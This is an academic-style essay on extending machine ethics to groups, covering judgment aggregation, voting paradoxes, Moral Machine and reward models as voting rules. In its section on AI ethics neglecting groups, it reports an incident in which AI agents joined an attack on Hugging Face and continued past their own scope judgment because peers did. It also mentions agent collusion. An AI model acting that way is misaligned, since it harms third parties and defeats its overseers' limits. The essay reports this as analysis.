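# From individual machine ethics to the ethics of groups and institutions

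## What changes when a moral decision is made by many

Machine ethics is the study and design of artificial agents that take moral considerations into account when they choose. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) described the aim as machines whose behaviour toward users, and perhaps toward other machines, is ethically acceptable. Most researchers also want the machine to represent moral principles and be able to reason from them. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with the philosopher James Moor's example of a cash machine, which deals honestly with its customers only because programmers wrote it to handle transactions accurately. Its program contains no representation of honesty.

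Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people's values or judgments require. The usual method is learning from human feedback, in which people state which of a model's outputs they prefer and developers train the model on those preferences. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) also lists a method in which developers write down principles and use them to generate the training feedback. Value alignment overlaps a good deal with machine ethics, but a machine ethicist may well start from Kant or from utilitarianism, while an alignment researcher normally starts from what some set of people instruct, intend or prefer. As *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) points out, researchers on multi-agent systems sometimes also use "alignment" to mean that the objectives of individual AI models fit their collective objectives. Agents that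 fix prices together could be well aligned in that sense.

### One agent and its options

Much of the work in both fields starts from a single agent who faces a situation with certain options and must sort them into permissible and impermissible. In the slides for a talk on their work, Dietrich and List (2017) give this a simple mathematical form. A *context* is any situation in which an agent, human or robot, must act, and a *rightness function* R maps each context K to the set R(K) of actions permissible in it.

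Suppose a patient has refused a treatment, and a physician deciding alone can give it anyway, withhold it, or talk to the patient again. On most moral views, the set of permissible options R(K) contains the last two but not the first. R can select several actions, in which case the moral theory leaves the agent free to choose among them.

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) show that two parameters can represent any moral theory in a very large class: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how they matter. A simple utilitarian physician would consider only the total welfare each option produces, and would rank options with more welfare higher. Her colleague might also consider whether the patient agreed.

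MedEthEx, an early advice program for healthcare workers, is an example of the individual model. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, a biomedical ethicist trained the program on real cases. For each case, the ethicist gave the most ethical action and estimated how strongly each available action satisfied or violated each duty. The program used this information to form a hypothesis about how the duties weigh against one another, which it then used to advise on new cases. Because the program had only one teacher, it didn't have to deal with disagreement between teachers.

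### A committee with three questions

In hospitals it comes up all the time. Take an ethics committee with three members. They have before them a patient and a proposed treatment, and they must judge three propositions:

- p: the treatment offers a reasonable prospect of benefit.
- q: the patient has validly consented.
- r: giving the treatment is permissible.

The members have agreed beforehand that r holds exactly when p and q both hold, or r ↔ (p ∧ q). The conditions are close to two standard principles of biomedical ethics, that clinicians should promote the patient's well-being (beneficence) and respect her right to decide about her own care (autonomy).

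Committee members can disagree even when all of them are careful. They can dispute p because prognosis is uncertain. They can also dispute whether the patient consented, although that looks more like a plain fact. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes two competing intuitions about consent. One is that consent is a mental act, an inner choice by the person who consents. The other is that it is an act of communication that gives the other party a new power. A patient who signed the form without making up her mind has consented on the communicative account but arguably not on the mental one. Two members could therefore agree on everything that happened at the bedside and still disagree about q.

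A member's *judgment set* is her full list of answers. Because of the agreed link between the propositions, a member who answers every question and stays consistent has only four judgment sets open to her:

| p | q | r |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

The physician acting alone could stop there. The committee still has to turn three judgment sets into one, and this is the extension from the individual to the group. A *group* here means two or more agents, human, artificial or a mixture, who have to produce one judgment or decision between them. An *aggregation rule* is a function F that takes one judgment set from each member and returns one for the group:

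F(J₁, J₂, J₃) = J

With four judgment sets open to each of three members, there are 4³ = 64 possible combinations, and F must return a result for each. One such rule, though an unattractive one, is to adopt whatever the chair judges. There are 4⁶⁴ rules, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, that always return one of the four rows in the table. Taking a majority vote on each proposition separately is not one of them, because consistent members can produce an inconsistent majority, a problem called the *discursive dilemma*. The members therefore have to choose a specific rule for combining their views. *Social choice theory*, the formal study of how individual preferences or judgments can be combined into a collective one, is largely about what can reasonably be required of such a rule.

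### Where the committee comes from

Someone also had to decide that the committee has three members, that they judge p and q as well as r, and that their "yes" counts as permission. These decisions are part of the institution, not of the members' judgments. An *institution* is a lasting system of roles, rules and procedures that determines what its members may do and what their acts count as.

Three physicians who agree over lunch that the treatment is permissible have reached a collective judgment, but ward staff can't act on it. If the same three meet as the committee and follow its procedure, their agreement counts as the hospital's permission. The committee would still exist if the hospital replaced all three of them.

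Roles also determine who has a say. Murukannaiah and colleagues separate *stakeholders*, who have an interest in how a system works, from *principals*, the stakeholders who make choices in it. In their example of transferring a patient between departments, the nurse and the physician are principals and the patient generally is not. Similarly, the person with the most at stake in the ethics committee's decision has no vote. Her will enters the decision only through q, which others judge.

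The same authors distinguish a participant's moral outlook from the one that designers build into the system. Designers might aim to keep disparities between stakeholders small, or to maximise total welfare whatever the disparities, and the people who later work in the system may hold different views. A committee of convinced utilitarians can therefore end up applying rules that protect a single patient's refusal to the detriment of everyone else. An account of moral judgment that considered only the members' own thinking would have trouble explaining why they comply.

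### Four meanings of "higher-order"

Writers on groups and institutions often call the structures they study "higher-order", but there is no single agreed theory of what this means. Broadly, a *higher-order structure* is one whose objects are themselves judgments, rules, choice functions or responsibilities. The term has at least four uses, which come from different literatures.

In social choice theory, each committee member judges the treatment, and the aggregation rule combines their judgments.

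Among people who study norms, the phrase refers to norms about norms. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, report one such proposal by the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo. He wants primary rules that govern social norms for artificial agents, and secondary rules for creating, modifying and suppressing the primary ones as situations change. In the hospital, "obtain consent before treating" would be a primary rule, and a rule about who may amend the consent policy would be a secondary one.

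Responsibility can have levels too. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned no one, no reviewer is at fault, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the missing review.

Mathematicians and computer scientists call a function higher-order when it takes other functions as inputs. A *selection function* is higher-order because it takes the whole function from choices to outcomes and returns the choices an agent finds acceptable. For example, if a physician cares only about how long the patient survives, her selection function takes the function that assigns an expected survival time to every option and returns the option or options with the longest time.

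A result in one of these literatures doesn't carry over to another just because both use the same adjective. For instance, the committee could have a faultless aggregation rule, and the hospital might still not know whom to hold responsible when a treatment goes wrong.

### Did AI ethics neglect groups?

Murukannaiah and colleagues complained in 2020 that research on AI ethics was "dominated by work on individual agents", meaning studies of how an autonomous car or robot should behave in hypothetical dilemmas and of how a learning algorithm may produce biased decisions. They wrote that even researchers on multi-agent systems mostly analysed stakeholders' values in order to specify one agent. They argue that ethics inherently concerns several parties, because it involves one party's concern for another and a notion of justice. The paper is a short programme for future research and contains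 no count of the literature, so their claim about the field needs checking.

In an earlier survey of technical work on ethical AI, drawn mainly from leading conferences, Yu and colleagues listed eight works on individual decision frameworks and five on collective ones. This rough count is lopsided toward individual frameworks, though "dominated" may be a little strong. It also overstates the collective work, since two of the five come from a single author and another mostly sketches a possible way forward.

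The 2025 survey partly supports the complaint. Zhong and colleagues say they focus on methods for a single agent and discuss only a few multi-agent works. But they add that more such works exist, so their scope is an editorial choice and weak evidence about what the field as a whole produces. Their list of open challenges is perhaps stronger evidence. It includes, among many others, the reliance on English-language data, the blurred line between ethical principles and legal rules, and the lack of common standards for evaluation, but it has no entry on how a group should decide.

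Zhong and colleagues do cover collective judgment in their survey, but under supervised learning, alongside neural networks that classify moral cases. They discuss a 2018 system by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns a model of each respondent's preferences from an online survey about self-driving cars, then combines the models into one that represents the collective preference. They recognise that the system draws on social choice, but in their taxonomy aggregation is one more way to give a single machine a moral view. The single-agent work also has gaps, since nearly half of the papers they examined that start from explicit moral principles report no evaluation.

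Research on value alignment has changed since 2020, but the 2025 survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* still found few studies of systems made up of several language-model agents. Großmann writes that researchers typically frame alignment as a property of individual systems, but that their work has spread to populations of interacting agents. To show why, he cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. One agent's output classed the attack as outside the intended scope and then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

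Other recent proposals share this worry. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), agents that look aligned in isolation may settle into collusion once they communicate and interact repeatedly, so alignment should be treated as a property of the whole system. Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, call for tests of ethical behaviour at the level of the individual, the interaction and the system. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that formal rules may themselves produce forms of collective organisation that nobody intended.

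The complaint was fair enough in 2020 but is now too broad. Researchers do study groups of AI agents, though these recent proposals mainly address collusion, drift and unreliable cooperation. The hospital committee's members, by contrast, are sincere and cooperative, but they disagree about p or q and need to know what would make one collective answer better than another.

### Four positions

On the voting view, the group should do whatever a fair rule for combining its members' moral judgments selects. Defenders of group agency hold that an organised group can form and act on a judgment of its own, even one that most of its members reject, and can therefore be a moral agent itself. Those who model institutions as layered rules look to the norms under which the committee reached its verdict, and to the higher-order norms that limit which norms anyone may enact. Some philosophers object to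 all three views, arguing that no procedure can make a treatment permissible by itself. They think the committee should weigh the moral reasons for and against the treatment, allowing for uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

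## The case for deciding moral questions by voting

The case for voting starts from the fact that philosophers have argued about basic moral principles for centuries, while the hospital committee's patient needs an answer this week. If no member can show the others which moral theory is right, the group needs a way to decide that doesn't presuppose one.

Defenders of voting add that the people affected by a decision have equal standing in it. Kenneth May turned this idea into a theorem about choices between two options in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that majority rule is the only rule that meets his four requirements. The rule must accept every possible combination of votes (universal domain), treat all voters alike (anonymity) and treat both options alike (neutrality). It must also respond positively, so that extra support never hurts an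 option and breaks a tie in its favour. Neutrality is open to question in a hospital, because someone who thinks there is a presumption against treating a patient may want "yes" to need more votes than "no", just as many people want a presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

A related argument is that majority rule maximises total satisfaction with the outcome if everyone has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. This is a problem for the ethics committee, because the patient has a stake in the decision but no vote.

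The same reasoning now appears in work on AI. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should combine people's feedback by explicit and principled methods. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people accept and, based on a much older result, more accurate answers to factual questions.

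### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet considered a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. He made two assumptions:

- **Competence:** each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than ½ (but less than 1).
- **Independence:** given the correct answer, one voter's being right or wrong makes no difference to the chance that another is right.

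The theorem says that a majority of an odd number of such voters, three or more, is more likely to be right than any one of them, and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. Suppose each of the committee's three members is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

A majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time with three members, 68.3% with five, and about 98% with 101. But the theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when members are more often wrong than right. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger committee does even worse.

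The theorem applies only to questions whose right answer doesn't depend on how the group votes. Whether the treatment offers a reasonable prospect of benefit is at least close to such a question, and a hospital could check old predictions against what happened to the patients. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can also apply the theorem to whether giving the treatment is permissible. But even she would find it hard to establish the competence assumption, because to measure how often the members are right about permissibility she would need a list of correct answers from somewhere else. Someone who thinks morality is a matter of attitudes or convention can't use the theorem for moral questions at all, though he can still use May's argument.

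A more modest reading is that the right answer is whatever the affected population would say. This makes the committee's vote a sample from that population, and its accuracy a statistical question. But a large, careful sample from a prejudiced society would then count as accurate.

Independence is at least as doubtful. Suppose that in half of all cases the three members follow the same senior consultant, who is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judge independently. Their majority is then right 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.648 = 62.4% of the time. If all members always follow the consultant, a committee of any size is right 60% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in more realistic models of shared evidence, the majority's probability of being right has a ceiling below 1, such as the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Moral errors are probably more correlated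 than medical ones, since people who grow up together absorb the same moral views. Large majorities have supported slavery, and their size was no evidence that they were right.

The jury theorem supports voting on the factual parts of a moral question, provided the voters think for themselves. It gives much weaker support to voting on the moral part.

### A majority cycle over triage

With three or more options, there is a problem even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the committee has to choose a policy for allocating intensive-care beds when there are too few. It could treat the sickest patients first, treat those most likely to benefit first, or hold a lottery. The members rank the policies as follows:

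| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Sickest | Benefit | Lottery |
| Member 2 | Benefit | Lottery | Sickest |
| Member 3 | Lottery | Sickest | Benefit |

All three rankings are reasonable. Member 1 cares about urgency and thinks a lottery ignores everything that matters. Member 2 wants to save as many lives as possible and thinks treating the sickest first wastes beds on patients who will die anyway. Member 3 wants equal chances and particularly objects to the benefit policy because it puts people with chronic illnesses at the back of the queue.

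Members 1 and 3 prefer "sickest" to "benefit". Members 1 and 2 prefer "benefit" to "lottery". But members 2 and 3 prefer "lottery" to "sickest", so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever policy the committee adopts, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

If the committee votes between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes determines the result. If the first vote is between "sickest" and "benefit", "lottery" wins in the end, and if it is between "benefit" and "lottery", "sickest" wins. A chair who knows the members' views can get any of the three policies by choosing the order.

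Three members can rank three options in 6³ = 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, cycles become more common with more voters and more options. Real opinions aren't spread so evenly, and even small departures can make cycles much rarer. A voting procedure therefore has to provide for cycles, but they are not a reason to expect most votes to fail.

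### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some better rule could avoid the problem. He considered rules that take a ranking from every individual and return a social preference, and he proposed five conditions:

1. **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every logically possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings. (A ranking is transitive if someone who places x above y and y above z also places x above z.)
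2. **Ordering.** The social preference is always complete and transitive.
3. **Weak Pareto principle.** If every individual strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social preference between x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no individual whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others prefer.

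Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of individuals, two or more. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering.

The triage rankings help to explain why. Endriss (2011), in *Logic and Social Choice Theory*, gives a short proof that works with *decisive* coalitions. A coalition is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. By the Pareto principle, the whole committee is decisive. Now suppose members 1 and 2 are decisive as a pair. Both prefer "benefit" to "lottery", so the committee must too. It then has two possibilities:

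- It ranks "sickest" above "lottery". Only member 1 does so. By independence, the committee will side with member 1 on these two policies whenever the members split this way, whatever they think of "benefit".
- It doesn't. Then "benefit" is above "lottery" and "lottery" is at least level with "sickest", so "benefit" must be above "sickest". Only member 2 thinks that, so the committee sides with member 2 alone.

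The Pareto principle and independence then extend this power from one pair of policies to every pair, so either member 1 or member 2 is a dictator. By the same argument, any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition, so repeating the argument in any finite group leads to a single dictator.

The committee must therefore give something up, and each way of doing so has a moral drawback. It could restrict the rankings it accepts. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't occur if the options lie on a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Tax rates often fit this pattern, but the three triage policies don't. Discussion might bring opinions closer to it, and experiments with deliberative opinion polls are consistent with this. The committee could also accept an incomplete ranking that places one policy above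 another only when all members agree, but then each member has a veto.

Most real voting methods give up independence. The price is that different methods, each reasonable, can disagree about the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

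The *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority preferences, which form a cycle here, and drops the one with the smallest margin, A over B, so B wins. If A, B and C were triage policies, the choice of voting method would decide which patients get a bed, and the 23 ballots wouldn't determine which method to use.

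Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Amartya Sen argued that social evaluation can require information about how much people gain or lose, on a scale that allows comparisons between them. With such a scale, some rules satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's other conditions. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. They are hard to make for welfare, and it's even less clear what the common scale would be for moral judgments. The committee, for example, would need a way to compare member 1's objection to the lottery with member 3's objection to the benefit policy.

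Defenders of voting can fairly reply that the theorem is about combining rankings, whether they come from different people or different criteria. A physician deciding alone who ranks policies by several criteria and wants one overall ranking faces the same difficulty, so taking the decision away from the committee doesn't remove it.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Sen found a different conflict, between unanimity and individual rights. His condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each decide alone between at least one pair of whole states of society. For example, if two states differ only in the colour of your bedroom walls, your preference should settle which is socially better.

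Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. Lewd has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, so "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads". Prude has the same right over his own reading, so "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle makes the ranking circular.

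According to the theorem, no aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, the weak Pareto principle and minimal liberalism while always avoiding cycles. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't require independence.

In medicine, the obvious right of this kind is the right to refuse treatment. Sen's result implies that a hospital can't promise both to honour such rights and to follow every unanimous preference. One response is to discount "meddlesome" preferences about other people's private affairs, but in a hospital many of these come from relatives who love the patient. Other critics say Sen misdescribed what a right is. A defender of voting can exclude rights from the vote and let the committee decide only what those rights leave open. This seems to me the most sensible reply, though it means the rights can't come from the committee's vote.

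### The Moral Machine and a vote by model

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) describe the self-driving-car system that Zhong and colleagues mention in their survey. They credit a 2016 position paper by Greene and colleagues with first connecting computational social choice, the study of algorithms for collective decisions, to ethical decision making. Greene's group asked whether a system could represent ethical principles as the preferences of a "dummy" agent, in effect an extra participant with no person behind it. Noothigattu and colleagues instead used the preferences of real people, in a system with four steps.

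The data came from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The groups varied in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and how many they included of each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs. The dataset contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

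**Learning a model of each person.** Each outcome is a list x of 23 numbers that describe it. The system looks for a list of weights β for each respondent, so that β·x is the value she typically places on outcome x. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise to each value. The probability that she chooses x over another outcome z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The system chooses the weights that make her actual answers most probable.

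In the summarising step, the system averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one, because the car might have only a fraction of a second to decide, too little time to run every model.

When the car meets a new dilemma, the summary model implies how often each ranking of the available outcomes would occur, and the system treats these frequencies as votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with this model, the outcome with the highest average value would win under a large class of voting rules, including every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The car can therefore calculate one value per outcome and pick the highest, without counting votes. The designers intended voting only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding harm had failed and the law gave no answer.

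They tested the summary on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing its choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This measures how much the system loses by averaging, but not whether the individual models predict people well, which their simulations give some reason to doubt. With 30 comparisons from each simulated voter, the learned models picked the same winner as the true ones 84.3% of the time, and Moral Machine had fewer than half as many comparisons per person.

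The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result by assumption. After averaging, the electorate consists of noisy copies of one average respondent, so the disagreements that produce cycles are gone. Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two outcomes differ by one unit in a single feature, to which 60% of people give a weight of +2 and 40% a weight of −4. The average weight is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the summary model chooses the outcome without the feature, even though the individual models imply that about 59% of people would choose the other one. The high agreement in the tests suggests that such cases were rare in the Moral Machine data, but they could be common on questions that divide people more sharply.

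*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the approach with a definition of dominance in which one option beats another if a majority prefers it, and found that this selects the same option. The paper left open whether voters could manipulate the outcome.

### Reward learning as a voting rule

By 2026 researchers had applied the same analysis to language models. Developers usually use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a *reward model*, which gives each response y a score r(y). The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because this model gives each response a single score, it treats disagreement as noise around a shared standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI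 Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that if people really disagree, the training procedure is combining their preferences, whether or not anyone chose the rule for combining them.

In an idealised setting with unlimited data and a model that can give every response any score, the rule is in effect the Borda count. A response's Borda score here is its win rate, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. After training, the model's predicted win rate for each response equals its actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the responses by Borda score. If developers first replace the individual answers for each pair with the majority's answer, they get Copeland's rule instead, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

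The Borda count favours compromises that most people find acceptable, which critics say makes it favour bland answers. It is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. Three people rank A, B, B′ and two rank B, B′, A, so A gets six points and B gets seven. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This is a practical problem because language models often produce paraphrases. One proposed repair gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

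Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they must score all responses with one limited set of parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues studied models whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features. They proved that for a broad class of training objectives, including the standard one, the model can score y′ above y even though everyone prefers y. This can happen because the weights must fit all the comparisons at once, and a better fit on other comparisons can outweigh the error on this pair. Ranking y′ above y violates the Pareto principle, which even very crude voting rules satisfy.

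Ge and colleagues also proposed an alternative, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses that some weighted sum could still put there and picks the one with the highest Copeland score, but it never places a response above one that everybody prefers to it. This rule satisfies the Pareto principle and three majority or monotonicity conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a learning algorithm that breaks the Pareto and pairwise-majority conditions less often than the standard linear model, on artificial and real data. Most such work treats the responses as unrelated options, whereas *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies a setting with distances between them.

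A more radical alternative, the *maximal lottery*, replaces the single score with a set of probabilities over the options, chosen so that, on average, no rival option or lottery beats it in a majority comparison. In the triage example, each policy gets a probability of ⅓. For the 23 voters above, the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C, so the Borda winner becomes the least likely choice. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the idea to whole models, by training a model to do at least as well as any rival when people compare their responses.

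Comparisons show which response people prefer but not how much they care, so any method that relies on them can miss the response with the highest total welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that see one anonymous comparison per person, Nash learning has essentially the smallest possible worst-case loss if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Lotteries suit chatbots, which vary their answers anyway, but they suit the hospital committee less well. Many people accept a lottery for beds, but few would accept one that decided whether treating a patient without her consent is permissible.

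### Who votes, and how?

A more basic objection is that the voters may not represent the people affected. Moral Machine's respondents were whoever visited the website, and AI developers often recruit people through crowdwork platforms. Conitzer and colleagues agree that this needs more thought and suggest using representative samples, like those for citizens' assemblies, or elected representatives, with other people speaking for small children and animals. They also propose a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, so that developers can combine predicted ratings for a sample that matches the affected population. That would correct for a skewed set of volunteers, but it would count predicted votes from people who were never asked. Somebody also has to decide who is affected before any vote can take place.

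Respondents may also be careless or badly informed. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of this noise cancels out, but that is true only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. They have a better reply in a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

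People's answers can also be hard to interpret. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, and used the results as weights for breaking ties in a kidney exchange. Noothigattu and colleagues object that favouring a young patient over an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean society values the young patient nine times as much. People can also become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences. Conitzer and colleagues are unsure whether developers should correct for such effects, since a "correction" could remove real information or serve as an excuse to discard inconvenient answers.

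Voters can be dishonest too. Suppose one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The average is 5, but the first evaluator can pull it down to 4, closer to his own rating, by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, every non-dictatorial rule that accepts all rankings and always picks a single winner will sometimes reward a false ballot. The median avoids this problem if we assume that each evaluator wants the result to be as close as possible to his own rating, which rules out some rankings.

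Finally, a ballot records what a person prefers but not why. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system that asks people to justify how they rank responses by saying how well each one satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately and then combine the ratings, treating each principle as a voter. However, Arrow's theorem applies to principles as much as to people, and a group that votes on its reasons as well as its verdict can run into the discursive dilemma.

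## Why majority judgments on linked moral questions can contradict each other

The ethics committee can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose member A thinks the treatment offers a reasonable prospect of benefit (p) and that the patient has validly consented (q), so she judges it permissible (r). Member B agrees about the benefit but thinks the patient signed the form without making up her mind. Member C accepts the consent as valid but thinks the prognosis is too poor.

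| | p (benefit) | q (consent) | r (permissible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three members respect the agreed link, r ↔ (p ∧ q), but their majority judgments violate it. For each condition, they vote two to one that it is met, yet they also vote two to one that the treatment is not permissible.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this pattern in 1986 and called it the *doctrinal paradox*. In their example, a court must find a defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract and he broke it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poisson had found a similar problem in 1837. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit argue that the paradox has little to do with legal doctrine, since it can arise in any group whose judgments have to fit together.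 They describe it as a *discursive dilemma*, in which a group can't always both follow the majority of its members on every question and keep its own judgments consistent.

The majority is inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of judgment sets, or about 9% of the time if all combinations are equally likely. With opinions spread this evenly, the figure rises towards 25% as the committee grows. In a very large committee, p and q each have an even chance of a majority, so both have majority support about a quarter of the time. But r almost never has a majority, because only about a quarter of the members accept it. Real opinions are less evenly spread, which can make the dilemma rarer or more common.

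### Agendas and judgment sets

An *agenda* is the set of propositions, with their negations, that a group must judge. The committee's agenda is {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r, ¬r}, where ¬ means "not". B's judgment set is {p, ¬q, ¬r}. A judgment set is *complete* if it contains at least one proposition from each pair, and *consistent* if all its propositions can be true together, given the agreed link. Here, majority voting on each proposition gives {p, q, ¬r}, which is complete but inconsistent.

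The propositions p, q and ¬r form a *minimally inconsistent* set, which means that they can't all be true together, but removing any one leaves a consistent set. Majority voting can produce contradictory judgments exactly when the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. A set of two can't cause the problem, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to accept both contradictory propositions. Three majorities needn't have a member in common. In the committee, A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C accept ¬r, so no member accepts all three.

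The majority cycle over triage policies has the same structure. It consists of three propositions: "sickest first is better than benefit first", "benefit first is better than a lottery" and "a lottery is better than sickest first". Any two of them are compatible. Each had two supporters, and no member accepted all three.

### List and Pettit's theorem

Perhaps the committee could avoid contradictions with some rule other than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so under three conditions:

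1. *Universal domain.* The rule accepts every combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment sets. A set is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from it.
2. *Anonymity.* The result depends on how many members hold each judgment set, and not on who they are.
3. *Systematicity.* If exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither, and the same pattern must hold for every combination of judgments.

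According to the theorem, no aggregation rule that meets these conditions always returns a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set. The theorem applies to groups of at least two members whose agenda contains two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. The committee's agenda qualifies because the members treat r as equivalent to p ∧ q.

The proof uses the votes in the table. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. Since p, q and ¬r have two supporters each, the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept ¬p, ¬q and r, which is also a contradiction because r implies p.

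For a larger committee with an odd number of members, we can add pairs in which one member says yes to everything and the other says no to everything. Each pair adds one supporter to each of p, q and ¬r, so their support stays equal. With an even number, members can split equally over r, so the rule has to accept either both r and ¬r or neither.

The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even rules that follow the minority. Systematicity is the most questionable of the conditions. It requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on what members think of that proposition, which is called *independence*, and it also requires all propositions to be treated alike. But r differs from p and q because members accept or reject it based on what they think about those two.

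### Dietrich and List's theorems, and Arrow's

Giving up anonymity, such as by letting the chair's vote count for more, helps little. Dietrich and List (2005) show in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (journal version 2007) that if a rule satisfies universal domain and systematicity and always returns a complete and consistent judgment set, it either copies one fixed member's judgments or reverses them all. Reversal is ruled out in the hospital case because it can produce inconsistent judgments. Reversing C's judgments, for example, would mean that the treatment has a reasonable prospect of benefit, that the patient hasn't consented, and that treating her is permissible.

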